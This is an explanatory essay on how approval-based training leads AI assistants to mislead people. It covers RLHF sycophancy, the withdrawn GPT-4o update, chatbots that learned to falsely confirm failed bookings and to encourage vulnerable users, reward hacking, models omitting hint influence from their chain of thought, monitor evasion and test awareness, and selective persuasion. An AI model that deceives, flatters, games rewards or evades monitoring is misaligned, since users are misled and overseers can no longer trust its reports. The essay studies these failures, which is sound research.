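The experiment has limits. Both models had about 7 billion adjustable numbers, which was small even in 2024, and evaluators had only three minutes, which isn't long enough to read several thousand words. Evaluators given an afternoon would surely have caught more. But Wen and colleagues note that the ratings developers train on often come from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each, so the evaluators had more time than many of those users take.

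*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern using other measures. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression.

### Training on users' clicks

Paid raters usually know nothing about the person who asked the question, and the model has no information about the raters. But when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the model has information about them from the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what training on such clicks could do. They simulated the users with other language models because an experiment on real people would have been expensive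 and possibly unethical.

One chatbot in the study helped users make bookings, such as flights, with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot started as a standard model with safety training, but after a few rounds of training on this feedback, it was telling users that their bookings had gone through. A real traveller would discover the failure at the airport, too late to change their rating.

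In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and liked replies that encouraged them. Real users wouldn't all react this way, so the researchers repeated the training with only 2% of users liking such replies. The background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and went on giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify them when the notes didn't call them gullible.

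In the hospital example, moving the tablet to the exit fixed the incentive, because patients then knew how long they had waited. A later rating didn't help in another of Williams and colleagues' settings, where simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the advice and then rated the rest of the conversation. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic, but smokers also enjoy cigarettes for many years before they get ill.

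The damage was hard to undo. Mixing in standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but it did make the models look better on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of them instead, by asking about the weather in New York. Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the most harmful models, and showed none in the model that targeted 2% of its users.

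These results depend on how other models simulated the users, and they give little indication of how often real products mislead people. They do show that models easily learn the harmful strategies in training when the clicks reward them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Half a year later, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

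OpenAI trains its assistant on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

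OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April. The updated assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who claimed to be both a "god" and a "prophet". GPT-4o replied, "That's incredibly powerful." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison's blog post, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission in that statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

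By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

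The trial with users was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model does well in training and again in the trial. The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written standards for how its models should behave, and some noticed a problem. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the clicks, and OpenAI says only that they probably amplified it.

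### How often assistants agree, and what it does to people

Restoring the old version removed an extreme case, but ordinary assistants also agreed with people too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did.

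The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one poster who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. In the top human reply, a forum user explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

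Reddit's verdicts can be wrong, and they may be harsher than those of most people's friends. But the models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of plainly troubling actions, such as lying about when a document was sent or copying a supervisor's signature. The study included GPT-4o and other models that companies have since replaced, so its percentages describe assistants from about 2025.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured how this agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends,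 by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Participants stated these intentions immediately afterwards, and the study didn't check whether they went on to apologise.

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more eager to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. RLHF would turn these preferences into a reward, even though the replies had just made the participants' judgment worse.

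In the experiment that varied whether the reply was labeled as written by a human or an AI, the label made no significant difference. But flattery had more effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. A tool that people see as neutral may therefore mislead them more when its answers depend on what they want to hear.

### Is approval to blame, or reporting?

Someone who agrees with Karnofsky can reply that all of this is evidence against one way of training a chatbot. His tool would have calculated an answer and printed it, without being trained on human ratings. Replacing the training signal may remove the problem, while the system goes on reporting to people as before.

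Wen and colleagues ran a version of this test. They trained the same models again but rewarded them only for giving the right answer to the reading question or writing a program that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and when the models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often than the ones trained on the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, nothing had rewarded good explanations, and the arguments were so unconvincing that many evaluators chose "unsure". This strongly supports the reply, since the models still did nothing but report and only the reward had changed.

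The researchers could score correctness because other people, with no time limit, had already worked out the right answers. A hospital manager who asks a chatbot which rota to adopt has no answer key, and wouldn't need the chatbot if she had one. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts just enough reward from sycophantic answers to stop them becoming more common. In the rota example, it would take 0.85 points off the wrong answer and hold it at 20%. But developers can apply this correction only where they know that the user's belief is false.

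The programming result is also a problem for the reply. That model was trained without human approval. Its reward came from an automatic check that ran two easy tests on each program, and the model still learned to write programs that fooled people, because the check missed the same errors as the evaluators did. Removing human approval therefore isn't enough if its replacement misses the errors that people miss.

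Karnofsky was right that reporting doesn't by itself create a reason to mislead. But anyone who builds a general assistant has to choose some training signal for questions that nobody can grade reliably, and human approval has been the convenient choice.

### Rewarding honesty separately

A chatbot's reward usually mixes accuracy with helpfulness, tone and popularity, so an honest answer can score lower than a pleasant one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately. After the model answers, the operator asks it for a confession, a second output that lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a broken rule raises the confession's reward and does not affect the answer's reward.

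In an honest confession about the rota question, the chatbot might list "say whether the rota caused the fall" and then admit that its answer ignored the other hospitals. The manager would still have read the wrong answer. As OpenAI says, confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model shouldn't simply learn to lie in the confession too. Their example is a programming problem so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so the trick has the higher expected reward. When the model then has to confess, a denial may also fool the judge half the time, but an admission that points to the line of code that does the cheating is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, confessing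 honestly has a higher expected reward than lying.

OpenAI tested this by training a model with a deliberately weak judge scoring both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted to nearly all of its failures.

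In a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure includes cases where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess nearly 9% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that most of these failures came from real confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. It describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

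The argument for confessions is weakest for errors that people can't find, which are the ones that matter most here. An admission is easy to verify because it points to a specific fault, but "I complied" is as hard to verify as the answer itself. A judge who missed the error in the answer will probably believe the denial too. A model that became good at predicting which denials the judge would believe could earn the reward by denying the faults that people can't find, as ARC's human simulator does. Today's models may not be capable of this, or honesty may be easier for them, but OpenAI's experiments can't show what a much more capable model would learn.

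Other groups have tried different separations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an add-on that operators switch off while the model writes its normal answers, so training the reporter can't make those answers worse. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a method that changes the answers themselves. It collects the model's answers to plain questions after a short instruction to be honest, then trains the model to give the same answers when someone pushes it towards different ones. The user's approval isn't part of the training signal, but if the model's original answer is wrong, it will learn to repeat the error under pressure.

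Honesty training in general has had modest results so far. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), it lowered one model's rate of deception from 21% to 17% or 18%, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the training had no effect or even increased deception. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared it with a trained "observer" on several kinds of misbehaviour. The honesty-trained model did better on sycophancy and worse on reward hacking, which means using tricks to earn a high score without doing the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.884 and the observer averaged 0.907. The honesty-trained model's training examples came from a different model, which may have held it back.

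Barak and colleagues also found one test on which confessions seemed to get worse with training. The model had been told that it wouldn't be released if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. More broadly, they acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out what nobody thought to ask. They think its written reasoning could reveal some of those things, because it doesn't have to follow a fixed form.

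## A reasoning model that writes out its steps

OpenAI's confessions followed a set form, and a reward model scored them. Many assistants also write a chain of thought before they answer. It is looser in form and can run to thousands of words, and developers often leave it unscored. An operator who reads it seems to see the reasoning itself, as Karnofsky promised.

Suppose the hospital manager asks such a model whether rota A or rota B would give shorter waits, and adds that she likes B. The model writes two pages of working and recommends B. She wants to know whether her remark influenced the recommendation, and whether she can tell from the two pages.

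### Text as working memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. It then adds the token to the text and starts again at the bottom of the stack. Within one pass, information only moves up the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it into the text.

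A model may need to write out its steps to work out the effect of a rota. The queue at six o'clock depends on the queue at five, which depends on the queue at four. Suppose the model can calculate four hours of queues in one pass, although real models don't divide the work so neatly. It then needs at least three passes to forecast a 12-hour day, and it has to write down the queue lengths after the fourth and eighth hours so that later passes can use them. The chain of thought serves as working memory, like the paper a person uses for long division.

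Models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words in their written steps as people do, though they could in principle give those words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues therefore expect people to be able to read at least some of the real reasoning on hard problems. A model may also write out its reasoning on easier problems, where it doesn't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less dependable. For example, a penalty on long text might train a model to skip steps.

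The usual training method for reasoning models also helps, because the grader scores only the final answer and the model gets no reward for fooling a reader with a falsehood in its chain of thought. In this respect the chain of thought is much closer to the output of Karnofsky's tool than to that of a chatbot trained on clicks. It can even include statements that would lower the score if they appeared in the answer. According to Korbak and colleagues, models that exploit flaws in their training often openly write that they are doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

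Readers' opinions can still influence the reasoning indirectly. The same model parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too. Raters may also see the chain of thought and prefer agreeable ones. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing it to users, because this would pressure companies to make it look safe. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can hide a problem without removing it.

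Developers can also grade the text by accident, as happened when automated graders read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI argued that this hadn't made the text less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

### What the text can omit

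The model needs its written steps as working memory for the queue lengths, but not for its reason for preferring B. The manager's remark is already in the text that the model reads on every pass, so it can influence the answer without the model mentioning it. Two pages of correct arithmetic might therefore leave out the reason the model preferred B.

A model can answer some questions without writing out any working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, includes a quiz question about which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". The model was instructed to think about anything other than the question. Its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and some dust in the air, but the model still answered correctly.

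Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has deliberately interfered with it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined cases in which models took illogical shortcuts without acknowledging them. The researchers then asked the same models, in separate conversations, to look for illogical steps in their own work. Out of 69 questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, flagged all 13 in which people had confirmed a shortcut and 40 in which they had not. The first result suggests that the model could recognise errors it had passed over, but the 40 other flags weaken that evidence.

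### The hint experiments

To find out whether a remark like the manager's changes a model's answers, researchers can ask it a multiple-choice question on its own, then again with a hint towards one of the options. If the model switches to that option, they attribute the switch to the hint and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six kinds of hint in questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge: a professor's opinion, an earlier answer, a visual pattern, a label in the question's metadata, information about the grader, and an answer from a leaked source.

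As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an operator can't take length as a sign of candour. Further training on correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

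Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed its answers. Training method predicted a model's acknowledgment rate better than size did. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion, the hint most like the manager's remark, 53.9% of the time, and an earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

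These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment and on the kind of hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

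### Reasoning and answer compared

Most people who use an assistant read its answer and not the thousands of words before it. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". The study covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| | Answer contains a hint word | Answer contains none |
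|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contains a hint word | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning contains none | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader would have found no trace of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases by reading only the answers, but in about one-eighth by reading the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, was an extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers.

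Young suggests that training could cause this without an intention to deceive. Mentioning a leaked answer may help the model while it reasons but look bad in the text the user reads. This explanation fits how developers usually score the two texts, but the study didn't test it by changing the training.

The one-eighth figure probably makes the reasoning look more transparent than it was. A chain of thought can contain the word "professor" because it repeats the question, without acknowledging that the professor's opinion affected the answer. The word search found a mention of the professor in 97.5% of the relevant chains of thought, whereas the judging method in Young's other study found an acknowledgment in 53.9%. Words such as "pattern" and "source" can also appear for unrelated reasons. The search also included every case where the model chose the suggested wrong answer, even if it would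 have chosen that answer anyway.

### What a monitor can learn

Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be useful without being complete. They focus on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect particular behaviour from the text. The monitor is usually another language model that flags suspicious cases for people to review. It can catch a plan to cheat from one revealing sentence, even if the rest of the text poorly explains how the reasoning model reached its answer.

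Their best argument for relying on such a monitor is that the most serious misbehaviour, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably takes a lot of planning, and a model that needs working memory to plan has to put some of the plan into the text. But misleading the manager about her rota takes hardly any planning, because the model only has to favour the answer she already likes. The model is therefore less likely to need to write out its reasoning for a flattering report than for an elaborate plot, so the manager has to rely on its habit of thinking out loud, which is less dependable.

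In 2025, Guan and colleagues published a widely used set of three kinds of test that measure monitorability directly. In the first, the tester makes a controlled change to the input, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the tester gives the model problems with few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

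Influence is hard to measure. Suppose a tester asks about the rotas 100 times without the manager's remark, and the model recommends B 20 times. With the remark, it recommends B 50 times out of 100. The monitor reads those 50 chains of thought and flags 30 as influenced by the remark.

Some of the 50 would have recommended B anyway. If p₀ is the rate without the remark and p₁ the rate with it, the share that the remark must have caused is at least

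R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6

which is 30 of the 50. The monitor flagged a share d of the 50, also 0.6. Guan and colleagues' measure divides d by R, with a ceiling of 1, and here it gives the monitor a perfect score. This would be right if the 30 flagged cases were exactly the 30 that the remark caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show that this is only the best case. The flags might instead include all 20 cases that would have recommended B anyway, leaving just 10 for the 30 that matter. They prove that the true detection rate lies between

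max(0, (d + R − 1) / R) and min(1, d / R)

In the example, it could be anywhere from one-third to 1. More trials wouldn't narrow the range if these proportions stayed the same. The two limits are equal only if the model never recommends B without the remark, so a tester learns most from hints towards answers the model wouldn't otherwise give.

A monitor could catch every guilty case by flagging all cases, so the tests also penalise false alarms. A common score is the share of guilty cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of guilty cases and does not flag 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0.

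In Guan and colleagues' tests, longer chains of thought generally made models easier to monitor, and monitors that could read them did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. A full set of these tests takes many runs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that take less computation, which any capable language model can apply from a written prompt. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. Neither measure can establish that the manager's remark had no influence, because the model may write a complete and readable argument for B that isn't what produced its recommendation.

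### GPT-6 Astra

The most recent large set of results is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there.

Part of the decline appeared in tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths. Much of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less and more often left the chain of thought empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought.

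The gap remained in a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. The manager has to worry about the same thing, since her two pages might contain several good reasons for B without mentioning that she likes it.

Astra's final answers, however, mentioned their use of the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. On these questions, Astra's answers were more informative than Sol's but its reasoning was less informative, the opposite of what Young's results would suggest. This is an improvement for someone who sees only the answer. But a monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did still generally performed worse than it had with Sol.

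OpenAI measured how well the model could control its chain of thought by giving it instructions, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to each sentence. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. If a model can shape its chain of thought at will, that text is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the link between them depended on the instruction and on the monitoring test.

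Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI's warning about such evasion rests largely on these adversarial tests. OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide reasoning that it needed to write down for a task. That supports the working-memory argument, but the argument now covers fewer tasks because Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

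OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra's control increased. The increase happened especially during reinforcement learning, and the company is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain it. It is also fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the chain of thought. If so, not grading the chain of thought removes an incentive to make it misleading but doesn't guarantee that it stays informative.

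The chain of thought is still useful. Without it, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo Research's tests for deceptive behaviour would have looked far more reassuring. Apollo found that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that the low rates gave little evidence either way about how the model would behave elsewhere.

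OpenAI released Astra partly because, in the company's other tests, the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI is investigating what caused the decline and other ways to monitor models, including reading their activations and using confessions, which it had already tried.

### Training models to be easy to check

A developer could also train a model to write readable text, since rewarding only correct answers can make its text harder to follow. In an early OpenAI experiment, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was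 correct became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

The researchers' alternative was a game between two models. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger prover tries to write convincing solutions, which should be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on examples from both roles, and another round begins.

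Suppose the verifier rates a solution 0.8 points above the average for its batch. The prover's reward depends on its role:

| Prover's role | Solution is correct | Solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that the verifier doesn't rate above average gets −1. The sneaky role deliberately rewards misleading solutions so that the verifier can learn from them. When a helpful prover's answer is wrong, the penalty grows as its score rises further above the average. By contrast, a chatbot trained only on approval is rewarded more for a mistake that convinces people.

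Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. This loss of accuracy from training for checkable text is called the legibility tax.

The game worked when the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier used only a ten-thousandth, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen settings might explain these failures. They also suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

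Their method needs an answer key during training, which school mathematics has and the manager doesn't. It also aims to make solutions checkable, which is different from making them faithful, because a reader can check whether a solution is right without knowing how the model arrived at it. If the manager could check every step of the argument for B, it would matter much less whether her remark had influenced the model. She could check the queue calculation this way, but probably not a judgment about how many evening shifts the nurses will tolerate.

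Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model only to solve problems and a second, the translator, to put each solution into a form that a less capable system can check, while keeping the same answer. They design the training as a game whose stable outcomes are translators that are both faithful and checkable. This brings back Karnofsky's separation between calculating and reporting, but with a trained model instead of a fixed template for the report step.

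Fu and colleagues train models to use the chain of thought itself to describe what influenced them. In one of their three methods, a copy of the model receives extra guidance to explain how it used or why it rejected a planted hint. Other models screen the results for unclear explanations and reasoning that doesn't match the answer. The original model then learns to write the same kind of text without the guidance. Another method uses rewards from models that judge both the chain of thought and the answer, so it loses the protection of leaving the reasoning unscored.

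All three methods generally made the models easier to monitor on tests not used for training. But the results varied, and scores based on the upper and lower limits of the detection rate sometimes moved in opposite directions. For one small model on logic problems with answers planted as hints, the upper-limit score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-limit score fell by 6.22. These figures don't show whether the monitor became better at catching answers that the hints caused.

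## An adviser that chooses which true facts to show

Suppose such training worked perfectly, and the hospital manager could trust every sentence she read. Her adviser has gone through 400 pages of records about rotas A and B, but she has time to read only one page. The adviser has to choose which facts go on that page, and different facts might lead her to choose the other rota.

### A prosecutor who never lies

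Economists have worked out how much a sender can gain by choosing what evidence a reader sees. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She minds both kinds of wrong verdict equally, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the chance of guilt is 30%.

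The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose and why.

If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

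| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

Her verdict is right in 70 cases, the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation doubles the prosecutor's convictions compared with revealing the truth, but it doesn't make her verdicts more accurate.

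A stricter judge would limit him. If a share p of defendants are guilty and she convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least t, then at least a share t of the people she convicts must be guilty. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore

p / t = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

If she required a 90% chance of guilt, he could get convictions in at most a third of cases.

The prosecutor benefits because the judge must either convict or acquit. Evidence that lowers her belief in guilt from 30% to zero does him no harm, since she would have acquitted anyway, while evidence that raises it to 50% wins a conviction. If his reward rose in proportion to her belief, he would gain nothing on average, because evidence can't change a rational judge's belief on average. The manager must also choose one of two rotas, so an adviser that gained when she chose B could use the same method.

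The judge never holds a false belief, because she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Suppose she thought the investigation was neutral and wrongly implicated only one innocent person in ten. She would then put the chance of guilt at 30 in 37, or 81%, when it was actually 50%. Someone who reads an AI's summary without knowing how its contents were selected can easily make the same mistake.

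### When silence gives the adviser away

Thirty years earlier, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) had reached a much more reassuring conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer knows he earns more if she buys more, so she assumes anything he leaves out is bad news. His best response is to tell her everything.

Suppose the adviser gains if the manager chooses B. The manager knows that a trial of B cut waits by 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes, and she considers each figure equally likely. The adviser can give the true figure or leave it out.

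If the manager assumed that a missing figure was the average, 10 minutes, the adviser would show her any figure above 10. She should therefore conclude that a missing figure is 0, 5 or 10, with an average of 5. But then the adviser would gain by showing a 10 too, which leaves 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. It would then also show a 5, so the only figure it has no reason to show is 0. A manager who reasons this way learns the result of the trial whether or not the adviser mentions it.

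The prosecutor chooses what to find out and hides nothing, whereas the salesman already has the facts and chooses which to pass on. An AI adviser can often make both choices, since it decides which analyses to run and which results to report. Scepticism about missing results won't help the manager with an analysis that was never run, unless she knows that the adviser could have run it.

### An adviser who knows far more than the reader

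The manager could draw a conclusion from the missing figure because she knew about the trial. Milgrom says his model takes an extreme view of what a buyer can verify. The buyer can check both the facts about the product and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." One page drawn from 400 can't contain everything, so the manager has no particular reason to be suspicious when it leaves out a trial she has never heard of.

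Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes the others are no better than the worst he has shown. Her assumption is sensible, but how much she learns depends on how many facts he had to choose from.

Suppose that the adviser shows the manager five favourable facts about a rota, and that each fact about a good rota has a 60% chance of being favourable, compared with 20% for a mediocre one. If the adviser had ten facts to choose from, the chance of finding at least five favourable ones would be 83% for a good rota but only 3% for a mediocre one, so the five facts would be strong evidence that the rota is good. If the adviser had 100 facts, even a mediocre rota would almost certainly have five favourable ones, so the same five facts would be almost no evidence.

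The manager can't see which of these situations she is in. Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose stock of facts the buyer can't verify, but left that for later work. An adviser that knows a lot makes the problem worse, because it can find a page of favorable true facts about nearly any plan.

She also has to know which way the adviser is biased. A car buyer knows that the salesman wants a sale, but the manager may not know which rota would score better on her adviser's selection signal. If she knew that training had taught the adviser to favour the answer she already liked, she could discount its support for that answer. Otherwise, she might correct in the wrong direction.

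### The power to persuade and a reason to use it

The prosecutor wants convictions and the salesman wants commission, but an AI might be as good as they are at choosing facts and have nothing to gain from the manager's decision. If developers scored its summaries by how well readers could then answer questions with known answers, skill in choosing facts would make readers better informed.

Selective truth becomes a problem only if something rewards the adviser for what the reader decides. A company might score its assistant on how often customers accept its recommendations, or an operator might instruct it to promote a product. Researchers who study persuasion supply the reward or instruction themselves, so their experiments measure how much AI can sway people when given a reason to try, not how often an ordinary assistant tries.

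### What makes a model persuasive

In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

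The researchers also varied how the models argued, giving some only the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" and telling others to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did "deep canvassing", which political campaigners use in long personal conversations. The way a model presented its case therefore changed people's judgments even when it defended the same position.

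Giving the model information about the person moved opinions only about 0.4 points further on average. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a static 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the message alone still moved opinions by about seven points.

In another test, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the reader's opinion most. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. One small model's persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for models that companies had already trained extensively.

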